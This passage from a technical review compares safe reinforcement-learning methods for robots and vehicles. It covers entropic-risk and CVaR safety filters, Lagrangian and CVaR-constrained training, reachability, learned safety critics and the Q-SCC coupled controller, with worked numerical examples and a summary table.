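The barrier reward was much easier to tune, but its best policy was only slightly better than the best time-to-collision policy. The averages also depend on which settings Xu and Alrifaee chose to test. The barrier reward has one safety setting, for which they tried nine values. The alternatives each have two settings, and they tried 20 combinations for one and 24 for the other.

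The small corrections suggest that a filter added later would rarely interfere with the barrier-trained policy. Xu and Alrifaee did not test this, and without a filter the policy has no formal safety guarantee.

### What is known about entropic-risk filters

None of the filters in these training studies uses a risk measure. The perfect filter rules out failure, and the drone's filter guards against the worst model error within a fixed limit. The closest evidence comes from DiffCVaR, which outperformed a policy that received its CVaR filter only after training, but the two policies also had different network designs.

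Lederer and colleagues add the filter late in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much reward an agent would gain by training with an entropic-risk filter, or how dependent on the filter it would become. The method does allow such training. The designer can train the backup policy first, set the thresholds, and then train the nominal policy with the filter on. They can also easily add a correction penalty and start each run from a state in the inner set.

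The main obstacle is computation. The running robot's filter simulates 5,000 transitions at each control step, so 400,000 training steps would require 2 billion simulated transitions. The designer would also have to settle on β and ξ before training, because changing either one changes the environment in which the agent learned. If the filter is added after training, the same nominal policy can be used with every combination of β and ξ, so comparing different levels of caution takes much less computation.

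## How do these filters compare with other safe-RL methods?

A filter checks every action while the system runs. Most other safe-RL methods change what the agent learns, for example by limiting its average cost or making its objective risk-averse, and then let the trained policy act unchecked. Some methods limit the total cost over an episode (one run from start to finish), while others limit the danger at every state. These choices affect how well a method prevents rare disasters, what the designer must know in advance, and how much the controller must compute at each step.

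### A limit on average cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected reward while its expected cost stays below a limit d. Many training methods handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. They alternate between two updates:

1. Change the policy to increase its expected reward minus λ times its expected cost.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where C is the average cost of recent episodes and η is a small step size.

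If the agent exceeds the limit, the price rises until safer behaviour pays off. If the agent stays under the limit, the price falls.

An expected-cost limit can permit rare disasters. Suppose a crash has a cost of 100, nothing else has a cost, and the limit is 1 per episode. The agent may crash in 1% of episodes, because 0.01 × 100 = 1. A delivery robot that makes 10,000 trips could crash about 100 times and still satisfy the constraint. If risky driving saves time, nothing in the training objective favors a crash rate below 1%.

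With 100 equally likely starting positions, a policy can meet the limit on the average even if it always crashes from one of them, as long as it never crashes from the others. Discounting causes a similar problem. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for 0.66 instead of 100, so a policy that always crashes at that step also meets a limit of 1. The filter's safety value V is a discounted average too, but the filter recalculates it for each state the system reaches. As the danger gets closer, V rises and the filter intervenes.

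A designer can lower the limit to 0.01, which allows one crash in 10,000 episodes. But the multiplier λ responds only to costs that have occurred. With 30 episodes per update, 99.7% of updates would contain no crash, and λ would fall after each of them, so the agent would have to crash occasionally for λ to stay high.

Curi and colleagues point out that Lagrangian training generally cannot ensure safety while the agent is learning. Lederer and colleagues claim three advantages for filters over such methods: the designer can replace the task policy without redoing the safety work, the notion of safety is stronger, and the filter can ensure safety without first interacting with the real system. The third advantage comes from the distribution over models that the designer supplies. A constrained agent could also train on simulated systems from that distribution, but its safety limit would still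 apply only on average.

### Limits on the worst episodes

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) replaces the average in the constraint with CVaR. The agent optimises its expected performance while keeping the average cost of its worst episodes, for example the worst 5%, below a limit. A second version instead limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a given level.

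During training, the CVaR version also adjusts the cutoff ζ from the earlier CVaR formula, moving it towards the cost that only a fraction q of episodes exceed. Each unit of cost above ζ adds λ/q to the policy's penalty, or 20λ at q = 5%, while costs below ζ add nothing. The multiplier λ rises if the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

In the crash example, a CVaR limit of 1 at q = 5% reduces the permitted crash rate from 1% to 0.05%. An expected-cost limit of 0.05 would do the same, so CVaR adds nothing if crashes are the only cost and are rarer than q. CVaR becomes useful when there are also routine costs. Suppose one policy has a small scrape that costs 0.9 in every episode, and another has no scrapes but crashes in 0.9% of episodes. Both have an average cost of 0.9, but their 5% CVaRs are 0.9 and 18.

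CVaR filters apply the measure to the next step, while Chow and colleagues apply it to the whole episode, so in their method the best action can depend on earlier costs. Once an episode has passed the cutoff, every further cost makes the tail worse, but an episode with few costs so far can take on a small one without affecting the tail. Chow and colleagues therefore include the running cost in the state. They prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies in problems with finitely many states and actions. They tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and an online advertising task, where the constraint kept worst-case revenue above a yearly target.

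Later work has mostly tried to make this training more reliable. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trains four-legged robots under a CVaR constraint. It calls the direct policy update from Chow and colleagues "fragile" in practice and builds on proximal policy optimisation instead. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains that learning is slow when CVaR is the objective partly because only the worst episodes contribute to the update. At q = 5%, the update uses 5 episodes out of 100, so an agent can learn little from its successes.

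*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) is a successor that learns a distribution of future costs for each state and action, and penalizes the policy by λ times the CVaR of that distribution. It sets λ from the actual costs of recent episodes rather than the network's estimate. λ therefore still rises if the network underestimates the danger, but only after high-cost episodes have occurred.

It also matters which outcomes the tail covers. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to a constraint quantity defined for each state-action pair. If a robot crashes once in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, one step in 100,000 is a crash. With a crash cost of 100, the 5% CVaR is 0.02 over single steps and 20 over whole episodes, so a limit chosen for one would be useless for the other.

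In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) argue that sample estimates of CVaR become unstable when the permitted probability of a violation is very small. They limit value-at-risk instead, using a bound that needs only the mean and variance of the cost. For a permitted violation probability of 5%, the required margin is 4.4 standard deviations, the same as in Kishida's filter. They also derive worst-case bounds on constraint violation during training, which ordinary Lagrangian methods lack.

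### Risk aversion without a limit

An agent can also be risk-averse without an explicit constraint. Granados and Pacheco apply the entropic formula to an episode's total reward, with a negative β for risk aversion, and train a policy to maximise the result. A rare disaster late in the episode therefore receives the full exponential weight from the start, instead of affecting the result only through the average in V.

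The drawback is that the agent weighs danger against reward. At β = −1, a 1% chance of losing 10 reduces the objective by 5.4, as in the earlier gamble, so the agent accepts the risk if it gains more than 5.4 by doing so. If the gain exceeds the possible loss, no setting of β prevents the agent from taking the gamble. A filter with a hard constraint rejects any action that fails its test, regardless of the reward.

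Granados and Pacheco showed the effect of β in a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff. The agent moved in a random direction 20% of the time, and the penalty was 1 for each move and 10 for a fall. At β = −1, the agent took a longer path away from the cliff, and at β = 1 it walked along the edge. At β = −10, the estimated values exploded and the agent could not reach its goal.

Granados and Pacheco then tested their stabilised algorithm on three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each. Certain regions added random noise to the reward, and the agents learned to avoid those regions. The algorithm beat an earlier entropic-risk method on all three robots. It roughly matched a method that penalises variable rewards, except on the most complex robot, where it did better. But the added noise averaged zero and caused no damage, so these tests measure aversion to unpredictable rewards rather than avoidance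 of accidents. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that β needs tuning for each task and that their method may not always be stable.

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) combines risk aversion with a cost limit. The method ranks the episodes in each batch by total reward and gives the worst ones more weight in the policy update. In its pessimistic setting, an episode at the 5th percentile counts about five times as much as one at the 95th. In six navigation tasks, agents trained this way earned more reward than risk-neutral ones at the same permitted cost. The limit still applies to expected cost, so it has the same weakness as before.

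### Shields, predictive filters and reachability

The remaining filters differ in how they decide whether the system can still be kept safe after an action. A logical shield computes the safe actions in advance and looks them up during operation. Its guarantee can be absolute, but a finite model must represent all the uncertainty as possible moves by the environment.

A predictive filter checks whether an action is safe by planning from the current state, so it can adapt to a new obstacle without new training. However, a short plan can miss a danger that comes after it ends. If the car is 35 metres from the cliff, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a plan that covers two seconds of full braking looks safe because the car travels only 30 metres in that time. But the car is still moving at 10 metres per second and needs another 10 metres to stop,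 so it goes over the edge. The filter has to plan for the full four seconds the car takes to stop, or require each plan to end in a state known to be safe. A risk-sensitive filter avoids the long plan because V already summarises what the backup policy can do later.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also computes a value function in advance, but it records the lowest safety margin instead of a sum of costs. Let m(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to the cliff. In discrete time, the value satisfies

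W(x) = min{ m(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of W(x⁺) }.

The formula assumes the best possible actions and the worst possible disturbances. For the car, W equals the barrier function from the braking example. Every state with W ≥ 0 is recoverable, so the threshold is exactly zero and the designer doesn't have to search for ξ̄. A sum of costs, by contrast, can assign the same value to a long but harmless approach and a brief crash.

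The disadvantage is that designers usually compute W on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables require a million grid points, and the running robot's 17 would require 10³⁴. Designers also need to know a limit on the worst-case disturbance, whereas entropic risk can handle unbounded noise as long as its probabilities are known.

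### Learning a filter without a model

A safety critic is a network that predicts how safe it is to take action u in state x. Because the action is an input, a filter can test it without using a model to predict the next state. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier critics, including SQRL, which learns the probability of future failure and uses it to constrain the task policy, and Recovery RL, which adds a separate policy that takes over in dangerous states.

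Sue and colleagues train their own critic with rewards that separate recoverable states from doomed ones. The agent earns up to 1 per step while it is safe. On entering an unsafe state at step t, it receives a penalty of

1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ)).

The penalty grows with time to cancel the discount. At γ = 0.99, a fixed penalty of 100 would count for only 13 if the crash came after 200 steps, while the rewards up to then could add up to 87, so a doomed state could have a positive value. With the growing penalty, the crash always counts for 100 when discounted to the start of the episode, which outweighs any possible reward. Doomed states therefore have negative values and recoverable states have positive ones. But after 1,000 steps the penalty would be about 2.3 million, so the method requires a limit on episode length.

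The filter accepts the nominal action if its predicted value is above a threshold, which is zero in theory. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value. Unlike the risk-sensitive filter, it is not designed to stay close to the nominal action. Sue and colleagues prove that the system stays in recoverable states if the dynamics are deterministic and the critic is exact. They offer no guarantee for a critic with errors and recommend raising the threshold to compensate.

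Sue and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to drive around a central obstacle, with ten random seeds per method. The filter and two common alternatives, Lagrangian training and a large penalty for unsafe states, completed every test episode without a violation. The filter's average return was 7.1, compared with 2.8 for Lagrangian training and −2.1 for the penalty. A risk-sensitive policy without a filter averaged 13.4 but was safe in only 85.5% of episodes. These figures depend on a threshold of 67.38 found by a parameter search, so they don't show how the filter would perform with the theoretical threshold.

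On a real soft robotic limb, the filter kept the bending angle within 30 degrees while the task policy directed it to trace a larger diamond. The critic had learned in a simulator with a typical error of about 15 degrees. To make the filter work on the real limb, Sue and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 90, which made it very conservative. The filter is "model-free" in the sense that it uses no model itself, but its critic has to learn from failures, and a simulator is often the only practical place for them to happen.

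A risk-sensitive filter also can't use an ordinary critic of this kind to distinguish an action with a moderate outcome from one with a small chance of disaster, because the critic learns only the average outcome of each action. A designer could instead train a network to predict the average of exp(βV(x⁺)) for each state and action, which would allow an entropic-risk test without a model. This network would have the same numerical problems as other exponential values, and its predictions wouldn't account for disasters missing from its data.

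### Guarding against every plausible model

The confidence-based filter of Curi and colleagues requires an action to be safe even under the worst plausible model. To find it, they imagine an opponent that chooses the model's prediction error anywhere within a known range. The opponent is a policy, so ordinary reinforcement-learning methods can train it. The backup policy learns to reduce the safety cost while the opponent learns to increase it. While the system runs, the filter only has to guard against the opponent's next move. If the current state is already above the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

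Suppose the threshold is 10, and an action leads to V = 4 under nearly all models but to V = 13 under a model with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the set of plausible models includes the unlikely one, the confidence-based filter rejects the action. The risk-sensitive filter accepts it, because the entropic risk at β = 1 is only 4.1. If the unlikely model led to V = 25 instead, the entropic risk would be 13.5 and both filters would reject the action. The advantage of the confidence-based filter is that the designer doesn't have to supply a probability for each model.

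Curi and colleagues compared their filter with unconstrained SAC, a Lagrangian version of SAC, and Safe-CEM, which plans with a learned model. Each method ran for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps and could keep learning between episodes. The first task was to control an aircraft's pitch angle without letting it rise above zero. Only the filter avoided every violation, and its returns were similar to those of the other methods. In the second task, the Half-Cheetah robot had to keep its average speed below 2. The filter and Safe-CEM both avoided every violation, but the filter had a higher return. The two SAC methods had slightly higher returns than the filter but broke the limit.

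These results are stronger evidence about safety during learning than most of the other results, because the filter improved its model as it ran. But the first ten episodes used random actions, which happened to be safe from the chosen starting positions. If random actions could damage a robot, its designer would need another way to collect the initial data.

The published tests also do not show that entropic risk takes less computation. Lederer and colleagues call the search over actions and model errors computationally challenging, but Curi and colleagues call its complexity comparatively low because it covers only one time step. The confidence-based filter used 1,000 candidates in each of five rounds, or 5,000 per step, and the entropic filter for the running robot simulated 5,000 transitions per step.

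### Separate regular and emergency controls

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) divides control between two learners. A regular controller chooses an action u to keep the average running cost low, and an emergency controller chooses an action v to keep the system in the safe set. Both actions affect the system at every step. The paper's algorithm, Q-SCC, is a model-free method for problems with a finite number of states and actions.

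The emergency controller maximises the long-run survival rate. Under fixed policies, the probability of staying safe for n steps eventually shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, where Λ is at most 1. If Λ is 0.999, the system survives about 1,000 steps on average, and at 0.9999 about 10,000. The logarithm of Λ can also be written as

lim (1/n) log E[exp(c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁)],

where c_t is the logarithm of the probability of staying safe at step t. The average runs over an artificial version of the system that never leaves the safe set.

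This formula has the same exponential form as entropic risk, which is why Lin and colleagues call the problem risk-sensitive. But it has no β to choose and adds no caution beyond the survival probability. It only turns a product of probabilities into a sum. It even has the sign of a risk-seeking objective in Granados and Pacheco's convention.

Q-SCC learns both controls from the same experience but at different speeds:

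1. The fast part estimates how well each pair of actions protects future survival. The target for an update is zero if the next state is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the value of the next state divided by a fixed reference value. The emergency controller picks the action with the best value against the most dangerous regular action. It changes its choice only if the improvement exceeds a set margin, which prevents constant switching between similar actions.
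2. The fast part also estimates how much each safe state contributes to long-run survival.
3. The slow part teaches the regular controller to reduce the average cost, using transitions that Q-SCC reweights as if the system always survived. Its step sizes shrink faster, so the emergency values look almost constant to it.

Because failures drop out of the third calculation, the regular controller is not trained to avoid them, and safety depends on the emergency controller. Lin and colleagues prove that if some emergency policy can keep the system safe whatever the regular controller does, the policy that Q-SCC eventually reaches always keeps the system in the safe set. The guarantee does not cover training, when both controllers explore at random, or a policy obtained after a finite amount of training.

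A safety filter tests a proposed action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with the nearest safe one. The emergency controller instead chooses its action from the state alone, so it guards against the worst regular action even when the actual one is harmless. It also ignores performance, so it does not favor whichever of two equally safe emergency actions disturbs the task less.

The two experiments give the emergency controller a fairly easy task. In the first, an agent must cross a 5 × 5 grid with three unsafe cells. The emergency controller chooses between two modes, Normal and Shield. In Normal mode, the agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time. In Shield mode, this falls to 60%, but the environment blocks any move into an unsafe cell. The second experiment, CarGoal, reduces a simulated car to 169 safe states and one unsafe state, with the same two modes.

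Lin and colleagues trained Q-SCC and two Lagrangian-based methods, RCRL and RESPO, with 100 random seeds each. They then switched off exploration and calculated the probabilities of reaching the goal and of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions. In both environments, Q-SCC had no violations and a higher probability of reaching the goal than the other two, which had high violation rates. The paper shows these rates only in plots.

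An emergency controller that always selected Shield would also have had no violations, so the tests show that Q-SCC can learn to use an existing protective mechanism, but not that it can discover how to brake or steer away from danger. The other methods could choose Shield too, so Q-SCC's advantage in these tests is real, although those methods optimised a discounted objective while Q-SCC optimised an average one. CarGoal violates an assumption of the convergence proof, because some of its safe states can't be reached from others. Q-SCC stores a value for every combination of state and actions, so it would not scale to the running robot, where even ten levels for each of the 17 observed quantities would give 10¹⁷ states.

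### The methods side by side

The table compares typical versions of each method. "Safe during learning" means that the real system stays safe while the task policy is still learning. For filters, this assumes that the designer finished the filter before that learning began.

| Method | What it limits | Safe during learning? | Model needed | Form of guarantee | Online computation | Main weakness |
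|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic-risk filter | Risk of the next state's V | Yes, with a stated probability per step | Distribution over models | Probability per step | Search over actions with many simulated outcomes | Relies on the assumed distribution |
| Lagrangian training | Average cost per episode | No | None | Limit met only after convergence | One policy evaluation | Permits rare disasters |
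| CVaR-constrained training | Average cost of the worst episodes | No | None | Convergence to a local optimum | One policy evaluation | Learns from few episodes |
| Risk-averse objective | Nothing; weighs risk against reward | No | None | None for safety | One policy evaluation | High rewards can outweigh danger |
| Logical shield | Violations of a formal rule | Yes | Finite abstraction | Certain or probabilistic, if the abstraction is right | Table lookup | Hard to apply to continuous systems |
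| Predictive filter | Danger along a planned path | Yes, within the error limits | Model with error limits | A safe plan remains available | Planning over many steps | May be too slow |
| Reachability filter | Lowest future safety margin | Yes, within the disturbance limits | Dynamics and disturbance limits | Worst case | Table lookup | Handles few state variables |
| Learned safety critic | Predicted danger of an action | Only if the critic is accurate | None, but often a simulator | Holds for an exact critic | One or a few network evaluations | Errors in the critic |
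| Confidence-based filter | Average V under the worst plausible model | Yes, if the error limits hold | Model with error limits | Probability over K steps | Search over actions and model errors | Ignores how likely each model is |
| Q-SCC | Long-run failure rate | No | None | Holds for the limiting policy | Table lookup | Needs a small, finite problem |

### What the benchmarks compare

Several recent benchmarks compare filters or shields with constrained training, but none of those described below includes a risk-sensitive filter. *ProSh* (2025) tests a probabilistic shield against five constrained-RL algorithms on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three random seeds each. In most cases, PPO-Saute is the only one of the five that is safe during training, while others have more violations but earn higher rewards, which makes it hard to choose a fair baseline. Oh and colleagues also used Safety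 Gymnasium to test training with a filter.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with a filter to play a touchdown game, in which an attacker tries to get past a defender. It compares them with agents from four other methods: ending an episode at the first violation, penalising violations, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation. It also tests those agents with the same filter added after training, which separates the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of adding one afterwards. The same design would suit entropic risk, since a designer could give every agent the same risk-sensitive filter, then vary β at a fixed violation rate.

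No published study appears to compare an entropic-risk filter with Lagrangian or CVaR-constrained training on the same task. The Half-Cheetah test included only the nominal policy and one predictive filter, and the DiffCVaR crowd simulations used a CVaR filter. Curi et al. and Lederer et al. both set a speed limit of 2 in Half-Cheetah, but their results are not comparable because Curi et al. used runs ten times as long and a model that improved between episodes.

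### When another method is the better choice

Constrained training suits problems where the designer has no credible model and failures do little harm. In online advertising, for example, a bad episode loses some revenue, and the agent can learn directly from it. An entropic-risk filter would need a distribution over the ways customers might respond, and a poor guess would make its stated probabilities meaningless. Constrained training is much less suitable for a robot that a single fall could destroy, because the agent has to experience serious failures before it learns to avoid them.

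A trained policy also needs very little computation to run, because it evaluates only one network per step. On a small drone with a slow processor, an entropic-risk filter might have to use so few samples that it would miss the rare outcomes it is meant to catch. A learned safety critic is a compromise, since it still checks every action but needs no simulation.

An average limit is a natural way to express requirements about totals. For example, a delivery company might allow its robots to use 2 kilowatt-hours per trip on average. No single state violates this rule, so a filter that checks states can't enforce it. Adding the energy used so far to the state would let a filter enforce a hard cap on each trip, but would also add a variable to V. The filter still couldn't let a long trip use 3 kilowatt-hours because a short one had used only 1.

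A designer can use Lagrangian training and a safety filter on the same robot. The training can keep average energy use within a limit while the filter guards against collisions. The filter's corrections may change how much energy the robot uses, so the designer would have to train with the filter on or measure the average again after adding it.
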